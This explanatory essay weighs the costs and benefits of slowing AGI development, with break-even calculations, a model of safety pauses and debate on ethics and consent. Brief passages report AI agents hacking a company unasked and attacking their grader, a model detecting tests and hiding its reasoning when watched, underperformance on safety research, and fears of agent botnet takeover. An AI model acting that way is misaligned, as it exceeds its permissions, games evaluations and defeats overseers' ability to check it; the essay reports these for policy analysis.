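At least one headline supports the worry about misuse. The headline of Exame's *Arriscar a extinção para viver 1.400 anos?* (2026), a Brazilian news article, said that for this philosopher the risk of AI is worth it. The article itself was more careful, saying that the calculation applies to people who already exist. Another piece, *…it will actually be possible to cure most human disease*, quoted the line about risky surgery but first explained that it suits readers who won't sacrifice dying people for people who may never exist.

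Bostrom writes that his analysis "does not on its own imply" any particular policy, and he opens his conclusions by restating that the paper takes a person-affecting view. But the sentence in which he calls surgery the appropriate analogy doesn't repeat that condition, so it is easy to quote alone. The paper also ends with a slogan that sounds like advice. Busy officials are more likely to remember the slogan than the assumptions, and someone who wants to move fast could easily quote "swift to harbor" and leave out the part about pausing.

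## Worked example: what a one-year slowdown would cost and save

This example tests the proposal in Amodei's September 2026 essay, which would give developers an extra year or two to work on alignment, which means getting AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intend. He doesn't say how much this would reduce the risk or how much the wait would harm patients. Both effects can be estimated, though one much better than the other.

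### What Amodei proposes

The plan has three steps, which need not come strictly in order:

1. Each leading AI company gives a team of outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have. They check how it trains its models as well as the finished products, and report incidents. Banking supervisors sometimes work inside banks in a similar way. Anthropic has committed to this step whatever its competitors do.
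2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this is legally difficult and would need government support.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify that the other side is complying.

Outside evaluators could check whether a company that had promised to slow down was doing so, but they would not cause a slowdown by themselves.

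Amodei thinks that pausing in 2023 to study the models of the time would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Two things have changed his mind about the speed of AI development. Since about the summer of 2026, AI has been accelerating the research that produces the next AI. And in July, OpenAI agents hacked the company Hugging Face without being asked, and also tried to hack the program that was grading them. Amodei worries that in 6–12 months a similar swarm of agents could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

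The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* uses "pacing" to mean controlling when developers in a given country, or worldwide, build AI above a specified capability level. In the calculation below, a one-year slowdown means AGI launches in 2031 instead of 2030.

### The break-even for one year

A one-year delay can lead to at most a full year's deaths, which the UN projects at 63.6 million for 2026. A catastrophe that killed everyone would mean 8.3 billion deaths. The delay therefore saves lives on balance if it lowers the probability of catastrophe by more than 63.6 million divided by 8.3 billion, or 0.77 percentage points, for example from 10% to 9%. The slightly older figures of 62 million deaths and 8.2 billion people give 0.76 points.

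AGI prevents deaths only if the launch succeeds, so a 10% risk of catastrophe lowers the break-even to 0.69 percentage points. But if the cures took ten years to arrive, the relevant deaths would be the 80 million projected for 2040, which would raise the break-even to 0.96 points without the adjustment for failed launches.

A larger correction concerns the share of deaths that AGI would prevent. Let *A* be that share, *D* the deaths in a year, *N* the number of people alive and *P* the catastrophe probability without the delay. The fall in probability that pays for the year is

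*A × D × (1 − P) / N*.

If AGI launches a year late, then by 2040 it has had nine years to work instead of ten. Patients lose roughly the benefit of the tenth year, when AGI would have been doing the most good. *A* should therefore be the share of deaths prevented in that year, which was 26% in the middle estimate and 3% in the low one. The average share over AGI's first decade, 8% in the middle estimate, would be too low.

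| What a successful AGI would do | Loss from one year's delay | Break-even fall in catastrophe probability |
|---|---|---|
| Prevent every death | 63.6 million deaths | 0.77 points |
| High estimate (76%) | 48 million deaths | 0.58 points |
| Middle estimate (26%) | 17 million deaths | 0.20 points |
| Low estimate (3%) | 1.9 million deaths | 0.02 points |
| Postpone every death by ten years | 636 million life-years | 0.13 points |

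These figures leave out the factor (1 − *P*), which changes them little when the risk is small.

The last row assumes that AGI brings ordinary cures but does not end ageing. Suppose the average person would then have 60 years left instead of 40. Most people who die in a given year are old, so a cure might give each of them ten more years (an illustrative figure). On these assumptions, a one-year slowdown loses 636 million life-years. A catastrophe would take 60 years from each of 8.3 billion people, or about 498 billion life-years, so the loss from the slowdown is about 0.13% of the loss from a catastrophe.

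If AGI did end ageing, someone who died during the delay would lose about 1,400 years of life, and so would someone who died in the catastrophe. These losses cancel out, so the break-even returns to 0.77 points. Counting deaths therefore gives the right answer in the case that optimists describe, but overstates the harm of delay in the others.

If the launch is going to kill everyone, a year's delay gives everyone one more year of life, a benefit that a count of deaths misses. At a 10% risk, that benefit is 830 million life-years in expectation, while the patients lose 572 million (nine-tenths of 636 million). So in the case of ordinary cures, waiting a year would save more life-years than it lost, even if safety research achieved nothing. This holds whenever the risk is above about 7%, provided the catastrophe would follow soon after launch.

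### The input that matters most

The break-even reduction in risk varies about thirtyfold with the share of deaths AGI is assumed to avert, but hardly changes with the assumed number of annual deaths or the size of the population. Even the highest break-even is below one percentage point, and people disagree by far more than that about how much risk a year of research would remove.

The next table restates the break-even as the share of the risk that a one-year slowdown has to remove. The top row uses the superforecasters' median estimate for extinction by 2100, and the other rows span the middle half of AI researchers' answers.

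| Catastrophe probability without the delay | Cut needed if AGI would prevent every death | Cut needed in the middle estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.38% | More than all of it | 52% |
| 1% | 76% | 20% |
| 5% | 15% | 4% |
| 10% | 7% | 2% |
| 25% | 2% | 0.6% |

Someone who accepts the superforecasters' figure and expects AGI to prevent every death should oppose the delay, because even removing the whole risk would save fewer lives in expectation than the delay would lose. If the risk is 10%, research that removed a fourteenth of it during the year would be enough to justify the delay, even if AGI would prevent every death.

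### Does a year buy that much safety?

In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, the economist Gan (2026) estimates what a slowdown would cost and save, using a model whose main inputs come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project. The example covers the period from when AI can fully automate software engineering to when it outperforms the best human experts at virtually every intellectual task. At full speed, this period lasts 18 months and carries a 75% chance that humans irreversibly lose control. If outside assessors estimated each company's risk and the government capped it, the chance would fall to about 40%. This 35-point reduction is more than forty times the highest break-even.

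In Gan's model, a company divides its computing power among customers, research that makes AI more capable, and safety research. There is some danger each month from running the current model and some from moving to a stronger one. Safety research builds up a stock of knowledge, *S*, which reduces both:

*monthly danger = (danger of running the model + danger of advancing it) × e^(−S)*

To estimate how quickly *S* grows, Gan treated the AI Futures Project's regime of capped risk as a 12-month pause at the start and solved for the rate that would lower the risk from 75% to 40%. At that rate, a month of safety research at the usual effort removes 8.3% of all later danger. Nobody has measured how much a month of research removes. Gan chose the 8.3% to produce the 35-point drop, so the model can't confirm that a year of research would lower the risk by that much.

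The model is more useful for working out what a government could promise. Gan supposes the government wants to keep the monthly danger below about 5% and to delay no stage of development by more than 12 months, so that a rival can't overtake. One policy would meet both goals even if safety research is only 69% as productive as he estimates. For a year, the company puts all its computing power into safety. It then does the development it would have done at full speed, exactly a year late. Computing power doubles every six months in the model, so the same development work takes an eighth of the total instead of half, and the rest can go to safety.

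Under this policy the probability of catastrophe is 8%, against 75% at full speed. Customers lose 13% of the value they would have got from AI services over five years. The shortage is severe at first, because they get nothing for the first 30 months. A version with seven and a half months of pure safety research reduces the loss to 4.1% and also leaves a risk of 8%, but only if research is as productive as Gan estimates. If productivity is below 57% of that estimate, no policy can fulfill both promises.

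In the basic model, pausing early reduces risk more than pausing late. Pausing for the first month lowers the risk from 75% to about 72%. After about month 16, a pause raises the risk, because the model already in use is dangerous and little later danger remains for new knowledge to prevent. This result seems to contradict Bostrom, who would save the pause until AGI exists, because he and Gan differ over what researchers can learn from weaker systems. When Gan assumes that safety research becomes three times as productive on stronger models and that half of the early knowledge goes out of date, the best time to begin a year's pause moves from the start to month nine.

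Gan also shows that slowing down can backfire. If safety research achieved nothing, limiting capabilities research to a small share of computing power would raise the risk by about five points, because the company would spend longer running each dangerous model.

Few forecasters put the risk near 75%, but the proportions carry over to lower figures. Under Gan's formula, a 12-month pause removes about 63% of the accumulated risk. A 10% risk would fall to 3.8%, a drop of about six points. A 1% risk would fall by 0.63 points, which is slightly too little to offset the deaths caused by a year's delay if AGI would prevent every death, but more than enough under the middle estimate. If research were only a tenth as productive as Gan assumes, a 10% risk would fall by about 0.75 points, close to the highest break-even. The catastrophe Gan models is a loss of control, which some people might survive,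 so the pause could save fewer lives than these reductions imply. Even so, at a 10% risk, a critic of the delay has to argue that safety research is close to useless or that the pause itself would go wrong.

### If rivals do not slow down

This calculation assumes that the whole world waits. If one company pauses and another launches AGI on the original date, the pause neither delays treatments for patients nor makes anyone safer. If the rival is less careful, the pause could increase the risk. Suppose the leading company's launch would carry a 10% risk and the rival's 20%. A pause that made the rival ten percentage points more likely to launch first would add one percentage point of risk, enough to cancel the benefit of a year of modest research progress.

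*Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, which 1,224 employees of leading AI companies signed in July 2026, describes "intense competitive pressure" on every company and country not to slow down alone. The signatories asked the American government to help develop the tools for a coordinated slowdown, but they did not ask for a slowdown now.

In *Against SURA*, Alexander (2026) argues that if the race continues, careful companies can pause together only for as long as their lead over the next competitor lasts, perhaps two months or six. He thinks they should save the pause for the last moment, when nearly superintelligent systems could help with the research. The AI Futures Project estimates the leading country's lead at four to eight months, but thinks a rival would need about a year to catch up if the leader stopped. A one-year slowdown is therefore near the limit of what one country could do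 without an agreement and still keep its lead.

Geoffrey Irving, who puts the chance of extinction at about 50%, thinks a company could still do some good by pausing before its rivals do. *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (2026) proposes that the company stop training stronger models, move staff to alignment and products, and resume if nobody follows. That would limit the loss to the time the company spent waiting to see whether others paused. Irving concedes that a conditional pause is hard to agree on, because companies would have to act on ambiguous evidence about their rivals, which they seldom do.

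### What patients would still have during the delay

A slowdown need not take away the AI that people already use. *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (2026), from the career-advice non-profit 80,000 Hours, argues that if developers stopped building stronger models tomorrow, researchers could keep using the current ones, which could still transform medicine. But in *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, written for the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, Fist and Khan warn against taking a slowdown lightly, because further advances could bring new cures.

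Both points can be true, and *A* depends on the balance between them. If existing models and specialised tools would prevent half of the deaths that AGI would have prevented, the delay causes half as many deaths, and the highest break-even falls to 0.38 points.

Gan's safest policy would not protect patients in this way. Customers, including hospitals and drug companies, would get no AI services for 30 months. Even under the milder version, customers would lose about half the value of AI services over the first two years. A government could reserve some computing power for medical research, but Gan's model treats all customers alike, so we can't use it to estimate how much that would reduce safety.

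### If the time is wasted

A one-year slowdown does no good if it comes at the wrong time. Jurkovic (2026), in *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines*, thinks superintelligence could well arrive by early 2028 unless somebody intervenes. He says that if companies haven't solved alignment by then, avoiding a catastrophe will in many cases take a pause or drastic slowdown within 6–12 months. On that timeline, governments that spent two years negotiating a one-year delay would be too late. His dates are much earlier than most forecasts, but Gan's basic model also favours an early start.

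Developers also need a way to tell whether the extra year has made the system safer. According to 80,000 Hours, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could detect about half the time that researchers were testing it, and it wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading it. The testers said they could not establish whether the model was safe. Under those conditions, a year of work might produce a system that does better on the tests without being any safer.

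AI could speed up safety research, which is much of Amodei's case for acting now. But the newsletter *AI #194* reports that Astra underperforms on safety research tasks. If later models have the same weakness, they will speed up dangerous research more than safety research, and a one-year slowdown will achieve less than it seems to.

### Would a temporary pause become permanent?

wolajacy (2026), in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, gives an economic reason to fear this. The writer, who posts under that name on the forum LessWrong, thinks two forces drive AI: steadily improving chips and rapidly growing investment. Investment depends on momentum and on the mood of the markets, so it would be hard to restart once it stopped. A pause would "probably" mean an AI winter, a long period without money or progress, and humanity might then never build superintelligence.

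In *Live disagreements with people around me* (2026), Katja Grace, a founder of AI Impacts, finds this fear hard to understand, though she allows that she may be missing something. She compares it to that of a person on fire who doesn't want anyone to put out the flames in case they can never get warm again. She argues that if AI is as valuable as its supporters believe, people are unlikely to forget about it forever.

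The dispute matters because even a small chance that the pause becomes permanent can outweigh the year's deaths. Suppose AGI would end ageing and carries a 10% risk of catastrophe. Launching it gives each person an expected 1,260 years, and never launching it leaves them with 40. A 1% chance that the pause never ends would then take away about 12 expected years per person, compared with about ten lost to the year's deaths. To offset this loss, the pause would have to lower the probability of catastrophe by a further 0.9 percentage points. If AGI would bring only ordinary cures, 0.2 points would be enough.

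The historical evidence favors Grace's side of the argument about permanence. Funding for AI collapsed in the 1970s and again in the late 1980s, and came back both times. Some technologies do stay abandoned for a long time. No airline has flown passengers faster than sound since Concorde retired in 2003. But Concorde lost money and few people needed it, and wolajacy doesn't expect either to be true of superintelligence.

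A pause that lasts decades is more plausible than a permanent one, and Grace's argument does less to rule it out. A 5% chance that the pause lasts a further 20 years adds one expected year of delay, which doubles the expected deaths from delay. Some campaigners would welcome a pause that long. Alexander describes a plan for a worldwide pause lasting decades, which some supporters would try to extend indefinitely.

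The chance of an AI winter depends on the kind of slowdown. Under Amodei's proposal, companies would keep training and selling models, so investors would still have a reason to fund the next generation. Gan's safest policy would leave AI companies without customers for two and a half years, which would give investors much less reason to fund new models.

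## Whose deaths count, and whether causing a death differs from allowing one

The break-even calculation for a one-year slowdown counts every death equally, whether a patient dies waiting for a cure or AGI kills someone, and it gives no weight to people who would have been born later. Many people reject one or both of these assumptions, so two people could accept every number in the calculation, including the risk of catastrophe and the speed of safety research, and still disagree about whether to wait.

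### People who do not exist yet

The case for counting future people rests on arithmetic in Bostrom's 2003 paper. He supposes that an average star could support 10 billion people, and that the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, contains about 10 trillion stars. That makes 10²³ people alive at once. If each lives about a century, delaying settlement by a century forfeits 10²³ lives, hence his figure of over ten trillion a second. He gets a far larger figure, 10²⁹ lives a second, by supposing that star-powered computers could run simulated human minds.

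Someone who looked only at these numbers would want to hurry. But a delay forfeits only the lives at the start, while extinction forfeits all of them. Suppose humanity could use the stars for *T* years. A delay of *d* years loses *d*/*T* of the total value, and lowering the risk of extinction by *Δ* gains *Δ* of it. The delay is therefore worthwhile if

*d < Δ × T*.

With *T* at a billion years, this gives Bostrom's 10 million years for one percentage point, and a one-year delay pays for itself if it lowers the risk by one part in a billion. When only living people counted, and AGI would prevent every death, the break-even was 0.77 percentage points, which is nearly eight million times larger. (Bostrom used "astronomical waste" to mean the cost of delay, though later writers often use it for the cost of extinction.)

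The result depends on adding up value across people without limit, and on counting a life in the distant future as much as one today. Bostrom thinks his conclusion would still hold with some discounting of the future. It would fail at the 3% yearly rate economists often use, because a life a thousand years from now would then count for less than a trillionth of a life today.

The argument also supports only a temporary delay. *Longtermists should worry about AI not being developed* points out that never developing advanced AI could be an astronomical loss too. If humanity needs AGI to settle the stars, a slowdown that cut the risk of catastrophe by one percentage point but had a 1% chance of lasting forever would gain almost nothing.

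Philosophers disagreed about whether the absence of future people is bad long before anyone worried about AI. Torres (2025), in *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, separates the process of going extinct from the state of being extinct. Nearly everyone agrees that the process would be terrible if people suffered or died early. On what Torres calls an equivalence view, extinction is bad only if the process is, so humanity could end without anything bad happening if everybody freely chose to have no children. On a further-loss view, the absence of later generations is also bad in itself. Henry Sidgwick, a Victorian utilitarian, thought that a universal refusal to have children would be "the greatest of conceivable crimes". Derek Parfit argued that the difference between losing 99% of humanity and losing everyone is much greater than the difference between peace and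 losing 99%.

Torres holds an equivalence view of extinction and also doubts that superintelligence will kill everyone. But people who hold an equivalence view still count the 8.3 billion deaths that extinction would involve, so they can use the break-even for a slowdown unchanged.

Those who favour speed often reply that nobody can predict how a decision made today will affect people millions of years from now. They also find the reasoning repellent, because including 10²³ possible people makes everyone alive today count for almost nothing.

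Uncertainty is a good reason to distrust detailed plans for the far future, but a weaker objection to the claim that extinction would deprive later generations of their lives. The worry about rounding errors is more serious, but someone can reject the astronomical numbers and still give future people some weight. Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, cites a conservative estimate that 10¹⁶ more people could live on Earth alone. If each of them mattered only a millionth as much as a person alive now, together they would count for as much as 10 billion present people. That is more than the current population, so extinction would be more than twice as bad as the deaths alone.

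Still, Häggström now considers the whole subject an impractical detour. He sees no need to argue about people a million years from now when AI could kill everyone alive today by 2030.

### Would AI successors make up for the loss?

An AI that wiped out humanity might go on to build a civilisation of its own, whereas an asteroid might leave none. Barnett (2024), in *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*, asked what three moral views imply about this. Total utilitarianism aims for as much well-being as possible, here over the very long term. Another view puts the survival of the human species first, and a third puts people alive now or in the near future first. Barnett thinks a long delay for the sake of alignment looks clearly beneficial only if the survival of the species comes first, a view he finds unconvincing.

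Total utilitarians do not favour any species, so they would count the lives of AIs if the AIs were conscious and their lives went well. Some people who favour building AGI quickly conclude that the usual argument for delay sounds utilitarian but depends on loyalty to the human species. They compare an AI takeover to one generation ordinarily replacing another. They agree that a takeover would be a disaster for the people it killed, but say that ageing is also a disaster for the people it kills.

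One answer is that nobody knows whether such AIs would experience anything. A thermostat keeps a room at a set temperature, but few people think its preferences matter. An advanced AI would be far more complex, but we can be much more confident that humans have experiences. Another answer is that new generations share their parents' genes and much of their culture, so they usually care about many of the same things. An AI that had killed everyone to get its way would be unlikely to continue what people value. A comment under *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* adds that the kind of beings who exist might matter much more than their number.

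Defenders of the utilitarian objection say that our ignorance cuts both ways, since AIs might create more value than humans would. The formula for delay shows how much depends on this. Let *v* be the expected value of a future that AIs take over, as a share of the value of a future that goes well for humans. A takeover then loses only 1 − *v* of the future, and a delay is worthwhile if

*d < Δ × (1 − v) × T*.

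Even if *v* is 0.99, lowering the risk by one percentage point justifies waiting 100,000 years. A one-year delay fails the test only if *v* is at least 0.9999999. So total utilitarians should wait if they expect the AIs' future to be even slightly worse and hurry if they expect it to be just as good, but nobody can estimate *v* to one part in ten million.

Barnett is therefore right that the argument about asteroids does not automatically apply to AI. But uncertainty about *v* is not a reason to hurry. A year's delay loses a billionth of the future, and researchers could use that year to learn more about whether AIs are conscious and what they would do with power. Humanity could still hand over control later if that turned out to be a good idea, whereas extinction would be permanent.

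Most people who fear extinction are not total utilitarians. Imagined futures can show what they value. In one, everyone alive gets a century of excellent life, after which humanity dies painlessly and conscious aliens inherit the Earth. In another, everyone suffers two years of misery and a painful death, and a new set of humans replaces them. Many people would probably choose the first, which suggests they care more about themselves and their families than about the species. That supports Barnett's doubts about putting the species first, but it is weaker support for an early launch, which would put those same families at risk without guaranteeing them a good century.

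### Is delaying a cure a kind of killing?

Andreessen (2023) called slowing AI down "a form of murder" in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, referring to deaths that AI could have prevented. Murder is the wrong word, because murderers generally intend to kill or seriously injure someone, while people who want a slower launch are trying to prevent deaths. But people can be responsible for deaths without being murderers, so that milder charge still needs an answer.

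We ordinarily treat killing as worse than letting someone die. Someone who spends money on a holiday instead of giving it to a malaria charity might let a child die, but we don't treat that person like a poisoner. Some philosophers think this is a mistake. In 1975, James Rachels described a man who drowns his young cousin for an inheritance, and another who plans to do the same but finds the boy already drowning and watches. The second man seems as bad as the first. Defenders of the distinction reply that both men want the child dead, which makes any difference between their actions hard to see.

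A legal delay to AGI is harder to classify as causing or allowing deaths. Supporters of speed say that blocking a cure harms a cancer patient who dies without it, whatever we call the act. Their opponents reply that the patient's family would sue a factory whose chemicals caused the cancer, but not a scientist who retired a year before she would have discovered the cure, or an agency that refused her a grant. On this view, people have a right not to be poisoned but no general right to the results of other people's research.

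Supporters answer that banning research is more like pointing a gun at a surgeon to stop an operation than like choosing to retire. But force alone doesn't determine whether the people who would have been helped are wronged. A surgeon who walks out halfway through an operation wrongs the patient without forcing anyone, and someone who forces a scientist to retire wrongs mainly the scientist.

These examples leave out the possibility that the cure endangers other people. A closer comparison is a police officer who closes a bridge because engineers fear it will collapse. An ambulance has to take a longer route, and its patient dies. The officer has blocked a rescue, which is more than failing to help, but few people would call him a killer if the engineers had good evidence. If he had closed a sound bridge because of a rumour, the patient's family would have a serious complaint. Similarly,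 whether delaying AGI wrongs the sick depends mainly on how strong the evidence is that launching it is dangerous.

The charge of murder and the distinction between killing and letting die are both hard to apply to a drug regulator. Suppose one regulator delays a good drug for a year, and 10,000 patients die who would have lived. Another approves a lethal drug, which kills 10,000 people who would otherwise have been fine. Most of us would probably blame the second regulator more, partly because its victims are easier to identify. The first group's families may never learn that a drug could have helped. This difference explains the blame but doesn't justify it. A better reason to blame the second regulator more is that its victims were in no danger until they trusted it and took the drug.

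Andreessen's charge is too broad. It would make a regulator a murderer for any delay to a drug that turned out to be good, even if nobody could have known beforehand that the drug was safe. But it would also be a mistake to excuse every delay on the grounds that the disease caused the deaths. If the first regulator left the application in a drawer while he went on holiday, he would bear heavy responsibility for the deaths, even though he killed nobody.

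The distinction also applies differently to companies and governments. A company whose AGI kills people has caused their deaths, even if by accident. A government that permits the launch has allowed the company to take the risk, much as the second regulator allowed a manufacturer to sell the lethal drug. So a minister isn't plainly killing anyone either by delaying AGI, which blocks a possible rescue, or by permitting it, which lets a company endanger the public.

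People who think causing a death is worse than allowing one can give deaths caused by AGI more weight. If each counts as much as ten deaths during a delay, the reduction in risk needed to justify a one-year delay falls from 0.77 percentage points to 0.077. In Gan's model, a year's pause cuts a 10% risk by about six points, which would justify the delay with or without the extra weight. The weighting changes the verdict only for people who expect a much smaller reduction, such as half a percentage point.

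### Who has agreed to the risk, or to the wait?

Häggström imagines a taxi driver who asks the passengers for permission to jump a rising bridge. The jump would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. The passengers would refuse. Unlike the driver, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has asked almost none of the eight billion people whose lives new AI models might endanger.

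AGI could bring far greater benefits than a faster taxi ride, so we cannot use the example to judge how much risk is acceptable. It does show why people might expect to be asked. In medicine, informed consent lets each patient refuse treatment. Häggström accepts that this rule cannot work for a technology that affects everyone, because a single objector could stop it. He asks instead for democratic consent, through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters are well informed about it. In *Full speed ahead!* he suggests that launching superintelligence should need the agreement of "a solid majority of the world's population".

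But the dying have not consented to a delay either. A cancer patient might accept a 10% risk of catastrophe for a chance of a cure, and a ban would deny her that choice. A vote might not protect her, because less than 1% of the world's population will die in the next year. Majority rule would protect most people from a minority who want to take the risk, but it could deny that minority their only chance of survival.

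If launching AGI needs a solid majority and waiting needs none, waiting is the default, and Häggström's side has to justify that difference. It could say that a launch exposes people to a new danger, while a delay leaves them with the dangers they already face, but that argument relies on the disputed distinction between causing deaths and allowing them. A better argument is that voters can end a delay if they change their minds, but nobody can reverse extinction. Even so, being able to end a delay does not help the people who die during it. A vote that treated both options equally would let a simple majority choose between them, although young children, who would live longest with the result, could not take part.

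According to Häggström, polls suggest that most people in Western countries want to slow the race to superintelligence. But these polls do not measure what risk people would accept for a longer life. Someone might want slower AI because of job losses and still accept a small risk of death for a cure for ageing.

Häggström reports that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson would not stop AI development if the risk of extinction were below 2%, partly because AI might save humanity from other dangers. Aaronson calls this limit his "Faust parameter", after the scholar who made a bargain with the devil. Häggström warns against applying such a limit to each new model separately. If every release carried a 2% risk, humanity would more likely than not be extinct after 35 releases. A vote on AGI would therefore have to cover the total risk, including the risk from later models.

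Health economists study similar bargains with a method called the standard gamble, in which people say what risk of immediate death they would accept for a treatment that would otherwise restore them to full health. The answers don't apply directly to AGI, because the patient risks only her own life. She might accept a 20% risk for herself but refuse to impose a 1% risk on her grandchildren.

### Old and young, rich and poor

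If AGI would end ageing, a one-year delay exposes each person to roughly their own chance of dying in that year. The break-even of 0.77 percentage points is a world average. In a rich country, it is about 0.1 points for a 25-year-old and about five for an 80-year-old. If the delay lowered the risk of catastrophe by one percentage point, the 25-year-old would gain and the 80-year-old would lose. People in rich countries would start to lose from the delay somewhere in their sixties.

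The difference is also large for longer waits. In the example where the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, the best wait for the average person is about nine years. With death rates that are typical of rich countries and rise with age, the best wait is two to three years for the 80-year-old and over 25 years for the 25-year-old. Young people can wait longer because they are unlikely to die in the meantime. On 2019 death rates, a 25-year-old American man had about a 4.3% chance of dying before he turned 45.

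Bostrom argues for a shorter wait on behalf of the old, the sick and the poor by appealing to prioritarianism, the view that a benefit matters more if it goes to someone who is worse off. He says people in poor countries have fewer years left on average than people in rich ones, even though poor countries have younger populations, which on its own might favour waiting.

It is less obvious that old people are worse off than young ones. An 80-year-old has less time left but has already had a long life. Bostrom compares four ways of judging who is worse off:

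| What makes someone worse off | Who gets extra weight | Effect on the best launch date |
|---|---|---|
| Having fewer years left | Old and sick people | Earlier |
| Having lived fewer years so far | Young people | Later |
| Having a shorter life in total | Mostly older people in rich countries; unclear in poor ones | Earlier in rich countries |
| Dying before about 70 | Young people | Much later |

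He rejects the idea that what matters is how many years someone has lived so far. Suppose a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old both have a disease that will kill them at 30, and a single dose of medicine would let one of them live to 50. It seems wrong to give the 10-year-old a stronger claim just because he has lived less time. If we compare total lifespans instead, their claims are equal. In rich countries, comparing total lifespans gives extra weight to people around 80, because medical progress should let younger people live longer in total.

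The last row is what Bostrom calls the "full cup" view, in which a life is full after about 70 years and more years add little. On this view, an 80-year-old would gain little from a longer life, while a 25-year-old could lose 45 valuable years if AGI killed everyone. AGI might still improve the 80-year-old's health, but there would be much less reason to hurry.

Bostrom suspects that this view appeals to people because old age now often brings illness, loneliness and dependence. He sees no reason why life should stop being valuable at 70 if AGI restored people's health and their friends also lived longer. He also cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 or over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health. People making decisions on the patients' behalf underestimated how reluctant the patients were to give up time.

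The study is good evidence against the full cup view, but it creates a problem for another of Bostrom's claims, that people with a poor quality of life can reasonably accept a greater risk of death. These patients were in hospital, yet most valued a year in their present condition almost as much as a healthy one. They may have a strong reason to want AGI soon because they have little time left, but the study gives no reason to think they value that time less.

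Family ties complicate the conflict between generations. A grandmother might prefer a later launch for her grandchildren's sake, while they might prefer an earlier one for hers. Bostrom thinks these wishes roughly cancel out.

Giving priority to the poor is a reason to launch early only if the cures reach them. If AGI's cures spread as slowly as HIV drugs did in low-income countries, many sick people there would die before receiving them, despite having faced the same risk of catastrophe as everyone else. An early launch would then mainly benefit old people in rich countries. Anyone who wants to launch AGI quickly for the sake of the poor also needs a plan to pay for the clinics, staff and medicines.

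## What a burden of proof is, and what extraordinary claims require

People who hope AGI will bring cures and people who fear it will cause a catastrophe often demand that the other side prove its claim, and each side counts the other's failure to do so as a win. A burden of proof is a duty to supply evidence for a claim, with the rule that the claim fails if the evidence is insufficient. Lawyers have worked out in the most detail what a burden of proof involves.

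### Burdens and standards in court

The law divides the burden of proof in two. The burden of production is the duty to bring enough evidence for the question to be worth deciding. If a woman sues a shop over a fall and offers no evidence that the floor was wet, an American judge can end the case before a jury considers it. The burden of persuasion is the duty to convince whoever decides. If her witness says the floor was wet, the shop's witness says it was dry, and the jury can't tell whom to believe, she loses.

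The burden of persuasion therefore matters most when the evidence is inconclusive. Radford, in *Statistical Error and Legal Error*, quotes Justice Sandra Day O'Connor from a US Supreme Court libel case. She wrote that courts will sometimes be unable to establish whether a statement is true, and that the burden of proof then decides the case. If plaintiffs have to show that a newspaper story was false, some will lose even though it was false.

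A standard of proof is the strength of evidence that meets the burden. Justia's *Evidentiary Standards and Burdens of Proof in Legal Proceedings* describes three:

| Standard | What the evidence must show | Typical use |
|---|---|---|
| Preponderance of the evidence (in Britain, balance of probabilities) | The claim is more likely true than not | Most civil cases |
| Clear and convincing evidence | The claim is substantially more likely true than not | Some American civil cases |
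| Beyond reasonable doubt | No reasonable doubt remains | Criminal trials |

American governments need clear and convincing evidence to force someone into a psychiatric hospital or to end a parent's rights, according to the encyclopedia article *Burden of Proof*. In surveys, judges put "beyond reasonable doubt" at roughly 90% confidence, according to Ross in *The Philosophy of Legal Proof*. He adds that a criminal court can acquit a man of sexual assault and a civil court can still make him pay compensation for it. The claim that there is "no proof" of AGI's dangers or its cures can likewise be true by one standard and false by another, and people in the debate rarely say which standard they mean.

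### Presumption in argument

Richard Whately brought the legal idea into the study of argument in his *Elements of Rhetoric* (1828). For Whately, a presumption is a position that stands until someone gives a sufficient reason against it. Courts presume that the accused is innocent, and a family living in a house keeps it until somebody shows a better claim. Whately extended this to existing institutions, so the burden of proof falls on reformers.

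He said that a presumption in favor of a position doesn't make it probable. His example was Christianity. The apostles had the burden of proof when their religion was new, but he thought that once it was established, the burden passed to those who denied its divine origin, even though the events in dispute were the same.

A burden can also move within a single conversation. Douglas Walton, a Canadian philosopher who studied everyday argument, distinguished the burden of proof for a whole dispute from the burden of answering the latest point. If Anna claims that AGI will cure cancer, she has the burden for the whole dispute. If she cites good results from AI-designed drugs, Ben has to answer them, perhaps by pointing out that the trials were small, and then Anna has to reply. But if Anna responds to a request for evidence with "prove that it won't", she is trying to shift the whole burden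 to Ben without having met any of it.

### "Extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence"

The astronomer Carl Sagan made the maxim "extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence" famous in 1979, in a book that discussed levitation and visits by alien spacecraft. *Do Extraordinary Claims Require Extraordinary Evidence?* (Deming, 2016) traces the idea to eighteenth-century arguments about miracles. David Hume argued in 1748 that a miracle breaks a law of nature, so all the experience that established the law is evidence against any report of the miracle. In 1812, Pierre-Simon Laplace tied the word "extraordinary" to rarity. In his example, an urn holds a million balls, and all but one are white. Drawing the single black ball would be extraordinary, and a report of it would need strong support.

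Deming complains that Sagan never defined "extraordinary", which let others use the maxim against any idea that most experts reject. In 2007, for instance, geologists proposed that a comet or asteroid had caused a sudden cooling 12,900 years ago. They had found iridium and glass spherules in the sediment, but critics dismissed the idea as an extraordinary claim. The sociologist Marcello Truzzi defined "extraordinary" as "unexpected", but people differ in what they expect.

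Following Hume, Deming calls a claim extraordinary only if a massive amount of evidence supports its exact opposite. The claim that a dropped stone will hang in the air meets this definition, but the claim that people could build an aeroplane never did, because the objects everyone had seen fall had no engines or wings.

That definition is too lenient toward both "AGI would end most disease" and "AGI would kill everyone." It classes neither as extraordinary, since nobody has ever built an AGI and observed the results. But evidence about similar cases counts for something even when the match is inexact. Every new drug is a unique molecule, yet only about one in fifteen that enter human trials reaches the market, which is a good reason to doubt a company that promises success in advance.

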